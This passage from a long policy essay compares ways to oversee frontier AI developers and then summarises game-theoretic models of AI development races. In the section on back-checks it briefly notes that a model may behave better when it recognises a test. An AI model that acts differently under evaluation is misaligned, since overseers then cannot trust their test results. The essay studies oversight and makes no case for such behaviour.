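Companies would not need permission to release a model, so the design would hardly slow them down. It would improve safety only if certifiers required more precautions than companies already take for fear of being sued. Its legitimacy is weaker, because victims would give up a legal right and get nothing directly in return. A compensation scheme like the American one for people injured by vaccines might remedy this. Ball cites estimates that the vaccine scheme delivers 85 per cent of its money to victims, compared with about half in ordinary tort cases, but his proposal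 includes no such scheme for AI.

Ball expects some certifiers to be lenient, and proposes a safeguard to deter companies from choosing them. If the commission revokes a certifier's licence, all of its clients lose their legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a company $10 million a year and a year of protection is worth $200 million. The company should avoid that certifier if the chance of revocation is above 5 per cent a year. But if it could get a new certificate in three months, it would lose only $50 million of protection, and avoiding the certifier would make sense only if the chance exceeded 20 per cent. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence because doing so would punish careful companies along with careless ones, and that hesitation would weaken the deterrent.

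SB 813, a Californian bill with a similar exchange, failed this session. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot programme in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Fathom, the advocacy group that backed the Californian bill and where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, now wants participation to be compulsory for the worst risks. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* keeps the voluntary system for other harms and concedes that competition among verifiers suits the voluntary part better.

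### When companies choose their overseers

In all of these proposals, the developer would usually choose and pay the organisation that judges it. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw, because a verifier that finds too many problems may lose the contract to one that finds fewer. This is the main danger in any system of competing overseers. The clearest evidence on how to reduce it comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

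Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system. The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system.

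| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Independent checks on the auditor | Very few | Repeat measurements for 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Under the old system, the usual price of an audit was too low to cover the measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them. Many false readings fell just below the legal limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Gujarat's rules already allowed the regulator to strike off dishonest auditors and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

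Under the new system, engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat some of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants that had polluted most. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

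Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned, because plants would hire them again. A government that paid AI evaluators from a central fund but let companies choose them might therefore achieve much less.

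The conflict of interest carries over well to AI, since it comes from who chooses and pays the auditor. Back-checking is much harder to transfer, because two engineers who sample the same pipe by the same method should get similar results, while two competent AI evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Paying them to agree would discourage an evaluator from reporting something new. Back-checks would work better on narrower questions, such as whether a saved copy of a model refuses a fixed set of requests. Even then, a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Plants in Gujarat similarly knew when the auditor was coming and could run more cleanly that day.

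There are also far fewer frontier developers than factories. If three evaluators are qualified to examine five companies, random assignment has few possible pairings to draw from, and each evaluator may need months to learn a company's systems. An evaluator might also hope to work for the company later, as Karpf warned. Gujarat's plants had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could have their electricity cut off. The study therefore gives strong reason to stop AI companies choosing and paying their own evaluators, but not to expect an 80 per cent fall in false reports. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

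The FRONTIER Act includes some of these protections. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the industry and disclose their funding, and the Commerce Department could order another assessment to reproduce their findings, much like a back-check. But the developer would still choose its verifier. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so the main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence.

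Audits could also be funded by donations or a levy. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, has founded a non-profit institute to promote independent audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists charities, an insurance company and employees of AI companies among the institute's donors. Donations would remove the need for developers to pay their own auditors, but would be an uncertain source of money for a compulsory system. A levy on all large developers, paid into a central fund as in Gujarat, would be more reliable.

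### Compulsory insurance

LawAI would rather make developers buy liability insurance. A verifier that approves a dangerous company may lose its reputation, but an insurer that covers one has to pay for the damage.

Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that would cost other people $500 billion. A precaution costing $2 billion a year would halve the risk and so prevent $2.5 billion of expected damage a year. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so the precaution saves it only $0.25 billion a year on average (half a per cent of $50 billion), and the company doesn't take it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

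Now suppose the law requires insurance for the full $500 billion. If the insurer can see whether the company has taken the precaution, it can cut the yearly premium from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, and the saving covers the cost of the precaution. If the insurer can't see it, the premium stays the same whatever the company does, and the company no longer risks even its own $50 billion. The insurance then makes the company less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard.

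Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance improves safety only when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers can inspect a company, make it pay part of each loss, refuse to cover it or fund safety research. They have sometimes enforced strict safety codes, but they have also underpriced coverage to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers, because customers already punish companies for faulty products.

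For frontier AI, Trout recommends a narrow insurance requirement covering only catastrophic risks at a few large developers. A single specialised insurer would cover all of them, so they couldn't leave for a more lenient one. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so would want them to be careful. The law would also forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it alone owned. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

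This removes competition among overseers but somewhat reduces legitimacy. A mutual owned by the leading developers would be close to self-regulation and might set terms that a new company couldn't meet. The legislature would at least have to decide how much damage the insurance must cover and give public officials access to the insurer's inspections.

Insurers would also have trouble pricing the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers still did not develop good ways to verify customers' security. An insurer with only a few developers to inspect could learn more about each one, but would have no past catastrophes to base premiums on.

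The largest risks may also be too big to insure. If the company in the example had a $100 billion policy, the precaution would save it $0.5 billion in premiums and $0.25 billion in expected losses of its own assets. That total of $0.75 billion is still far less than the precaution's $2 billion cost. Insurance also gives no incentive to prevent a disaster that would leave nobody to make a claim.

Insurers can price only the claims that the law allows. If Ball's certificates protected developers from claims over misuse, insurers would have little misuse liability left to cover. A legislature could still use certificates for ordinary misuse and compulsory insurance for catastrophes, but it would have to define which harms count as catastrophes.

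### Safeguards prepared in advance

A conditional commitment is a promise to apply a specific safeguard if a measurement reaches a set level. A company might promise, for example, that any model able to carry out a cyberattack by itself will run only on computers cut off from the internet until outside testers have approved its safeguards. Until one of its models can do this, the promise places almost no burden on the company. Rivals may also find it easier to agree on a limit before they know whose model will reach it first.

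Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, bases such a system on the rules for banks that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which require more capital against riskier assets. One of its measures estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely connected model in the industry. If a model scores 100 for compute, 0.5 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach, the scores multiply to 5. If the company then connects it to many more of its internal systems and its reach rises to 0.6, the result is 30. The company would have to apply stronger controls, even though it had not retrained or released the model. Those controls might include isolating the model from networks, limiting its tools or paying for an independent audit.

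Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and for those with better access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as one hour, and an hour with only the public interface counts as 0.2 hours. A company that gave independent testers only the public interface would therefore need 5,000 hours of their work to meet a 1,000-hour requirement.

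Most controls would follow recent averages, which are harder to manipulate than a single test. But a model that passed a declared danger threshold would immediately trigger stronger controls. Controls would also tighten when the whole industry sped up. Mehta proposes to begin with a voluntary pilot, because neither of the American agencies chosen to run the system has the power to demand the reports.

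The weakness of this design is the measurement. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a test detects 90 per cent of dangerous models but also gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would correctly stop 45, miss 5 and wrongly stop about 47 safe ones. A more sensitive test would miss fewer dangerous models but delay more safe ones. Somebody has to decide how to balance those errors, and that decision is as much a question for the public as the acceptable level of risk.

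Triggers also become outdated. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on training compute would miss progress made in other ways, much as Kaplan later warned about perplexity. Someone must therefore be able to change the trigger. If the company can change it, the company can also weaken its promise just as keeping it starts to cost money, and companies have rewritten their safety policies before.

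### An independent agency

Economists have studied a similar problem with promises about inflation. Suppose a government promises to keep inflation at 2 per cent. If workers accept wages based on that promise, the government can then raise employment for a while by letting prices rise by 5 per cent. Workers expect this and demand 5 per cent more from the start, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977, and it became a standard argument for independent central banks, because people are more likely to believe a promise about inflation when the officials who must keep it don't face an election.

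A government that promises to block unsafe models will be similarly tempted to give in. By the time a model is finished, the company has spent billions on it, customers are waiting and a foreign rival may be close behind. Suppose a release is worth 100 to the company and safety work costs 40. If the company does the work, it earns 60. If it skips the work, it earns 100 when the government gives in and nothing when the government blocks the model. It will do the work only if it thinks the chance of being blocked is above 40 per cent. An agency with a secure budget and leaders on fixed terms could make the threat to block unsafe models more believable. Companies would then do the safety work early, and the agency would rarely have to block a model.

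The comparison with central banks is weaker on accountability. Governments publish inflation figures every month, so everyone can see when a central bank misses its target. An agency told to keep the yearly risk of catastrophe below 1 per cent could fail for years without anyone noticing. It could also be far too strict, as advocates of speed expect regulators to be. Its independence would make either mistake harder for voters to correct.

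Review dates in an agency's mandate make it easier to meet Scharpf's condition for legitimacy, that an elected legislature keeps ultimate control. But a company that expects the agency's powers to expire next year may wait instead of complying, so each mandate should last longer than it takes to develop a model. New Zealand limited its central bank's independence in another way, through a 1989 law that let the government set aside the bank's inflation goal for up to a year at a time, but only by a public order. An AI law could similarly let ministers overrule the agency, as long as they did so openly and took responsibility.

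In the United States, such an agency might not stay independent, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. The FRONTIER Act would instead give the power to stop a dangerous model to the secretary of commerce, whom the president can dismiss at any time. Under the bill, the department would review its rules every year and its thresholds every two years, though it could only raise the thresholds. Emergency orders would expire unless the secretary renewed them, and they would be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An overnight order like the one that cut off Anthropic's models in June would therefore have to follow this procedure if it was based on such a risk.

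### One release under two designs

Suppose a company has a new model ready for release, and an outside evaluator needs 30 days to discover that the model can break into well-protected computer networks. The table compares a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act with an independent agency that must approve such models before release. The verifier's dates after day 30 are the latest that the bill allows. The agency's timetable is invented.

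| Step | Licensed verifier | Independent agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the danger | A verifier the company chose, day 30 | An evaluator the agency assigned, day 30 |
| When the government hears | Day 37 | Day 30 |
| When the company proposes fixes | Day 44 | Day 40 |
| Who judges the fixes | The same verifier, day 51 | A second evaluator, day 50 |
| Last step | The company sends its response to the Commerce Department, day 58 | The agency approves or refuses, day 60 |
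| Before that step | The company may sell the model | The company may not sell the model |

Both procedures take about two months, but the bill lets the company release the model before the verifier gives its opinion. A harmless model could therefore go on sale on the first day. Under the agency's procedure, it might wait the full 60 days, which is half the time between model generations if they arrive every four months.

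The bill has a faster route if the verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent. The verifier must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, by day 33. If the secretary issues a temporary order the next day, the company must stop at once. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide, so the decision could come as late as day 74. The temporary order expires on day 79 unless the secretary replaces it with a final one, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed. The company can challenge the final order in court. These orders can also cover a model used only inside the company, whereas an agency that approves releases could not act until the company wanted to sell the model.

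A legislature could combine the two by letting most models go on sale immediately and requiring approval only for those that exceed a declared danger threshold. With the error rates in the earlier example, about nine models in 100 would have to wait, and one in ten dangerous models would go on sale without review.

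## Why rivals cut safeguards: models of a single race

A company may suspect that its new AI system is dangerous even though no test result has blocked its release, and its decision to release the system depends partly on how close its rivals are. Several researchers have modelled this pressure mathematically, usually by treating AI development as a single race with a finish line. Their numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, but their models specify the conditions under which a rational developer would cut its safeguards.

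### How far a leader can afford to be safe

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Then

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That team's safety level is also its probability of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 40 per cent chance of success and a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The losing teams' precautions don't affect the outcome, because those teams never finish their AIs.

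A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d* (the paper writes Δ). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *d*. It would then win, with a payoff of just under *s* − *d*. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

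*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which means *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

So the leader can set its safety level as high as *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower would overtake, because its payoff would be almost 0.3 from overtaking and only 0.25 from holding back.

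The teams might get there gradually. Suppose both start with complete safety. The follower cuts its safety to just under 0.8 and takes the lead. The original leader regains it with a tiny cut, and then the follower makes another. No single cut adds much risk, but the process stops only when the leader has fallen to 0.4 and the follower to 0.2. Both are then worse off, because they can expect 0.4 and 0.2 instead of the 1 and 0.5 they would have got with complete safety.

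Either a lead of 0.5 or an enmity of 0.2 would have let the leader be completely safe. Anything that narrows the lead, such as the theft of the leader's methods, therefore has the same effect as raising the enmity between rivals.

### Why more information can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and μ (mu) to measure the danger before anyone knows who is ahead. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas when μ is 2.

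| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know no capabilities | Disaster if each knows only its own | Disaster if each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams add danger in this table because they narrow the gap between the best two teams. The average gap is μ/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams, so it is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Enmity adds danger by making second place worse.

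Less obviously, information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows no one's capabilities, including its own, has no special reason to gamble. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones cut safety to have any chance of winning. Once they know everyone's, even a strong leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from knowing something true. In 2013 they thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies today can compare their released models on public tests, so they are closer to knowing everyone's capabilities.

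But the pattern has exceptions. When enmity is 0.5, μ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five teams than among two. When enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk with two teams is 42 per cent if they know both teams' capabilities and 56 per cent if each knows only its own.

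These results pose a problem for pacing, because Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators access to each company's unreleased work, and the evaluators might reveal that a rival is close behind. However, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so they cannot respond to what a rival does. Information about rivals is much more useful to companies that can respond to it.

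### Where regulation helps and where it only slows work

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts argue in *To regulate or not* that a rule against cutting safeguards does not always help, even if racing is harmful. In their model, two developers must complete a number of rounds of work to win a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions in every round, while an unsafe one saves that money and works faster but risks a disaster that destroys its own earnings.

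Suppose the prize is worth 10,000, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to reach it, and an unsafe one works 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers share the prize and earn 50 each per round. Two unsafe developers share it in two-thirds of the time and earn 75 each per round if nothing goes wrong. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize in that shorter time, earning 150 per round, and the safe one gets none of it. In the table, the unsafe payoffs are multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. All the payoffs leave out product sales and the cost of precautions, which are small here.

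| Chance of disaster | Each gets if both are safe | Each gets if both are unsafe | Unsafe developer gets against a safe one | Behaviour that spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe | Slows useful work |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Unsafe | Helps |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe | Changes little |

Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, as in the trust game of Alalawi and colleagues. A developer that is equally likely to meet either kind of rival compares 50 + 0 for being safe with 150 + 75, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, for being unsafe. Written generally, with speed meaning how many times as fast an unsafe developer works:

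both do better if both are safe when chance of disaster > 1 − 1/speed

safe behaviour spreads when chance of disaster > 1 − 1/(3 × speed)

With a speed of 1.5, the limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these limits, regulation helps because developers would race even though both would gain from restraint. Below 33 per cent, a rule only slows useful work. Above 78 per cent, developers are worried enough to act safely without a rule.

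The benefit of regulation therefore depends on how much time safety takes as well as how dangerous the technology is. If skipping precautions made a developer only 1.1 times as fast, regulation would help once the chance of disaster reached 9 per cent, so a 20 per cent chance would justify a rule. The upper limit of the range in which regulation helps also rises with more competitors, because a single unsafe developer is enough to win the race. With five developers, and a speed of 1.5 times for those who skip precautions, it reaches 94 per cent.

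*To regulate or not* also includes developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. In many repeated games, such players encourage others to cooperate. Here they do not change the limits when the prize is near, because an unsafe rival gains a decisive head start before they respond.

The problem can reverse when the prize is far away and developers depend mainly on current sales. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1, and users have a 50 per cent chance of discovering that a product is unsafe and refusing to use it. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster, two safe developers earn 1.0 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 1.2. But a safe developer with an unsafe rival earns 1.8, because it often gains the rival's customers, while the unsafe rival earns only 0.96. So each developer does better by being safe whatever the other does, and both end up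 with less than if both had taken the risk.

The paper concludes that a government should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race, such as by monitoring developers less. This follows only if developers' earnings are a good measure of everyone's welfare. The example is more useful as evidence that customers who can detect danger and leave may be enough to stop a race to the bottom.

### Does a fragmented industry race harder?

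*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides a limited budget between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first. In the model, spreading the same total budget over more companies shifts the industry's spending from safety to speed. This is a reason to be cautious about applying competition policy's usual preference for more companies to AGI.

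A company with a smaller share of the industry's spending on speed gains more by shifting spending from safety to speed. Suppose the industry spends 60 units on speed, and a company's chance of winning is its share of that spending. A company that spends 30 can raise its chance from 50 to 50.8 per cent by moving one unit from safety to speed. If six companies each spend 10, the same move raises one company's chance from 16.7 to 18 per cent. The smaller company is also less likely to win, so its weak safeguards are less likely to decide the outcome.

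In the model, companies can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they keep racing even though achieving AGI would on average make them worse off. Dziuda explained why in an interview with the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Chief executives can therefore sincerely fear AI and still spend billions on it.

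The critical size also affects whether governments should limit resources such as computing power. A bigger budget for each company always brings AGI closer. It can also make AGI safer when there are few companies, because they spend part of the extra money on safety, but in a crowded market it increases the danger. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

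Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that if one company binds itself to go slower, its rivals should slow down too. They also argue that companies may want common rules because these relieve the pressure on all of them. A company's request for regulation therefore does not prove that it is public-spirited or that it wants to shut out start-ups, although the rules it requests could still shut them out.

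Gan also finds that adding companies makes each one race harder, and tries to measure how much two causes contribute: the contest for the commercial prize, and the externality, which is the danger that each company's speed creates for the others. In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, against about 4 per cent if they chose their speed jointly. Removing the contest first would close more than 90 per cent of that gap, but the two causes magnify each other, so the result depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent in a less dangerous scenario. The contest matters a great deal in both scenarios, but neither shows that it is the only important cause.

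Having fewer competitors does not reduce the danger in every model. Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), models players who compete by pushing an unsafe activity further without knowing the level at which it would threaten them all. The danger arises when there are at least two players, and adding more makes them less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. In this model, a merger between two careful companies would not restrain the most reckless one.

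The case for consolidation is therefore weaker than the agreement among the other models suggests. Consolidation would also reduce legitimacy, an effect that none of these models includes. Armstrong and colleagues encourage teams to merge. A single merged company would have no rivals to race, but it would have far more power over everyone else, and a government that disliked its decisions would have no other company to replace it with. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest a cautious, publicly supported developer as another way to improve outcomes. This would give the public a more direct role, though the developer would have to be close enough to the frontier to affect what private companies do.

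### When a shared catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that danger, however large, won't frighten rivals into stopping if a disaster would hurt both equally. In its model, two rivals can each deploy AGI. The first to deploy, called the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π, the system is safe and produces a value *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise each side suffers a loss *D*.

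leader = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss (1 − π)*D* is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Suppose the winner takes everything, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, its value is 100, deployment costs 10 and each side loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower's is −200. Leading has a large negative payoff, but following is 70 worse. If each side lost 2,000 in a catastrophe, the payoffs would be −330 and −400, and the difference would still be 70.

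With these numbers, a player would rather lead than follow whenever the system is worth more than 12.5, but deploying is profitable only if the system is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A bigger catastrophe widens the region because it raises the upper limit without changing the lower one.

The calculation compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of success. If neither deploys, both get zero, which is much better than −130. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. RAND, an American research organisation, has published a model in which two players decide beforehand whether to accelerate. Tan reports that in this model both can hold back if they would lose more from a misaligned AGI than they would gain from being first.

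The cancellation also fails if waiting makes the rival's system safer. Suppose a player holds back and the rival deploys a year later, after more safety research. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, waiting is better than getting −130 now if the rival's chance of success has risen above 87 per cent. If the loss is 2,000, the threshold falls to 83.5 per cent. The size of the disaster therefore matters again, and a larger one favours waiting, as common sense suggests. Tan's argument is strong for the last days of a race, when a rival is about to deploy whatever happens, but much less convincing for the preceding years.

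Beliefs about safety can strengthen the incentive to lead. Suppose each player thinks that its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, though at least one of them must be wrong. To each player, leading now seems to prevent an extra 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000, which adds 100 to the advantage of 70. The more a player fears a catastrophe, the stronger this reason becomes. Tan calls it the "saviour premium" and cites the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of people who justify competing this way.

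In one of the two remedies Tan considers, a regulator could make the leader deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if the system has no independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region entirely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each side, which Tan accepts is impossible for a global disaster. Smaller deposits would still help, particularly against disasters that are severe but survivable.

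The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" under which the winner gives away part of its gains. Sharing works well only when the winner gets little more than the loser. In the example above, the loser would need a share of almost 49 per cent for the leader to wait as long as it should. A quarter share would only raise the value at which players rush to deploy from 12.5 to 25.

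Verification can make a race safer or more dangerous. A leader can stop worrying and work on safety if it learns that its rival is years behind, but a player that is behind may launch an unsafe system out of desperation if it learns that a rival is about to finish. Tan therefore wants to combine verification with a shared prize.

### What would change these results

Most of these races have one winner, and their results weaken if second place is worth having. In the first example, an enmity of 0.2 was low enough for complete safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and notes that other analysts doubt a lead would be decisive. Espionage might make the lead short-lived, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear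 deterrent even from a superintelligent attacker.

Mistaken beliefs can still start a race, because rivals act on what they expect. But beliefs are easier to change than facts about technology. The facts might also be changed. In Gan's model, if every company published its capability research at once, nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. In practice, companies would keep some findings private, and publication would also help foreign rivals.

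The assumption of a single decisive moment matters just as much. Real companies release one model after another and can watch what happens to their rivals' models. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies can deploy too early because of the advantage of being first, but may also deploy too late because they are waiting to learn from a rival's experiment. Premature deployment is more likely when the companies use similar technology.

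All the models also assume a trade-off between safety and speed or cost. That assumption is reasonable for months of testing, but less so for work that makes a product more reliable. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an AI developer sells access to companies that bear costs when its model is unsafe. These companies will pay more for a safer model, which gives the developer a reason to invest in safety, and competition among them generally increases that investment. Audits and fines increase it further but may slow adoption. Publicly funded subsidies raise safety and the developer's profits.

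In the example from *To regulate or not* with a 60 per cent chance of disaster, customers would have to pay each safe developer an extra 20 per round before safe behaviour started to spread, but the whole product market is worth only 4 per round. Customers can therefore reverse the result when companies care mainly about sales, as in the long race, but not when a huge prize seems close. Trout observes that industry leaders describe the pursuit of AGI in existential terms, which suggests that they think such a prize is close.

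Customers must also be able to tell which product is safe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that drug companies rarely race to the bottom, despite intense competition, because of strict approval rules, insurance, and patients and doctors who strongly prefer proven medicines. Buyers of AI struggle to evaluate safety and may care more about features. The comparison is good, but it doesn't show that markets produce safety unaided, since the approval process generates much of the evidence doctors rely on.

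None of the models gives proper weight to people outside the race. Even the "social planner" in Tan's paper, who is supposed to represent society, adds up the losses of only two players. In *To regulate or not*, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it and, in an extension, its competitors. This is why regulation seemed useless when the chance of disaster was below 33 per cent. If each disaster also caused outsiders a loss of 500 per round, ten times what a developer earns in a safe race, regulation would be worthwhile once the chance of disaster reached about 4 per cent. Counting what users gain from getting AI sooner would raise that threshold.

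## When rivals can slow down together

In most models of a single race, developers choose how careful to be and cannot change that choice later. Real companies can watch one another and change speed, so each can reward a rival's restraint or punish its haste. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when these rewards and punishments are enough to make two profit-maximising companies slow down without a government forcing them to.

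### Racing or keeping pace with safety

In the model, each company chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold marks the highest capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant speed *g*, below full speed. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Once that company exceeds it, both companies face the same hazard, which may rise as the company moves further above the threshold. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits.

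A company's profit rises at a rate α with each unit of capability it adds and falls at a smaller rate β with each unit its rival adds. If both companies add a unit, both profits grow at the rate α − β.

Suppose the two companies are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If they race, their profits grow by α − β a year and they face a hazard λ (lambda). If they pace themselves at speed *g*, their profits grow by only *g*(α − β) a year, but there is no danger. With a discount rate *r*, all future profits are worth the following multiples of this year's profit:

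pacing = 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing = 1 ÷ (*r* + λ − (α − β))

The hazard works like extra discounting, because a company that may not survive should count later profits for less. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the yearly growth in profits that the companies give up by pacing. Suppose *g* is 0.5, α − β is 0.04 and *r* is 0.10. Profits then grow by 4 per cent a year in a race and 2 per cent at the pace of safety, so pacing is better once the hazard reaches 2 per cent a year. Pacing is worth 12.5 years of current profit, while racing is worth 14.3 years if the hazard is 1 per cent and 11.1 years if it is 3 per cent.

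When the hazard rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. In this example, a hazard that starts at zero and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each year of racing has an effective hazard of about 2.1 per cent, just enough to make pacing better than racing.

Faster safety progress lowers the boundary. If *g* were 0.75 instead of 0.5, companies would give up only 1 per cent of growth by pacing, and a hazard of 1 per cent would be enough. Safety research can therefore make companies more willing to slow down, as well as make their products less dangerous.

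Below the boundary, the companies have no reason to cooperate. A hazard of 1 per cent a year adds up to an 18 per cent chance of disaster over 20 years, yet both companies in the example would race even if they could sign a binding agreement not to. Only outsiders would want them to slow down, as in Deadlock, so a government would have to impose the limit.

### Why a joint gain is not enough

Above the boundary, both companies would be better off pacing, but they may race anyway. Suppose company B always races. If A slows down when the two are level, B keeps advancing the frontier, so A loses ground without reducing the danger. If A has a small lead, it can keep the frontier at the safety threshold, but only until B catches up. Meanwhile A gives up α for each unit of capability it forgoes, rather than α − β, because B isn't holding back too. A is therefore better off slowing down alone only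 if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α.

If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, that second boundary is 5 per cent a year, which gives three regions:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 2% a year | Racing only |
| Intermediate | 2% to 5% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each company expects |
| High | Above 5% | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

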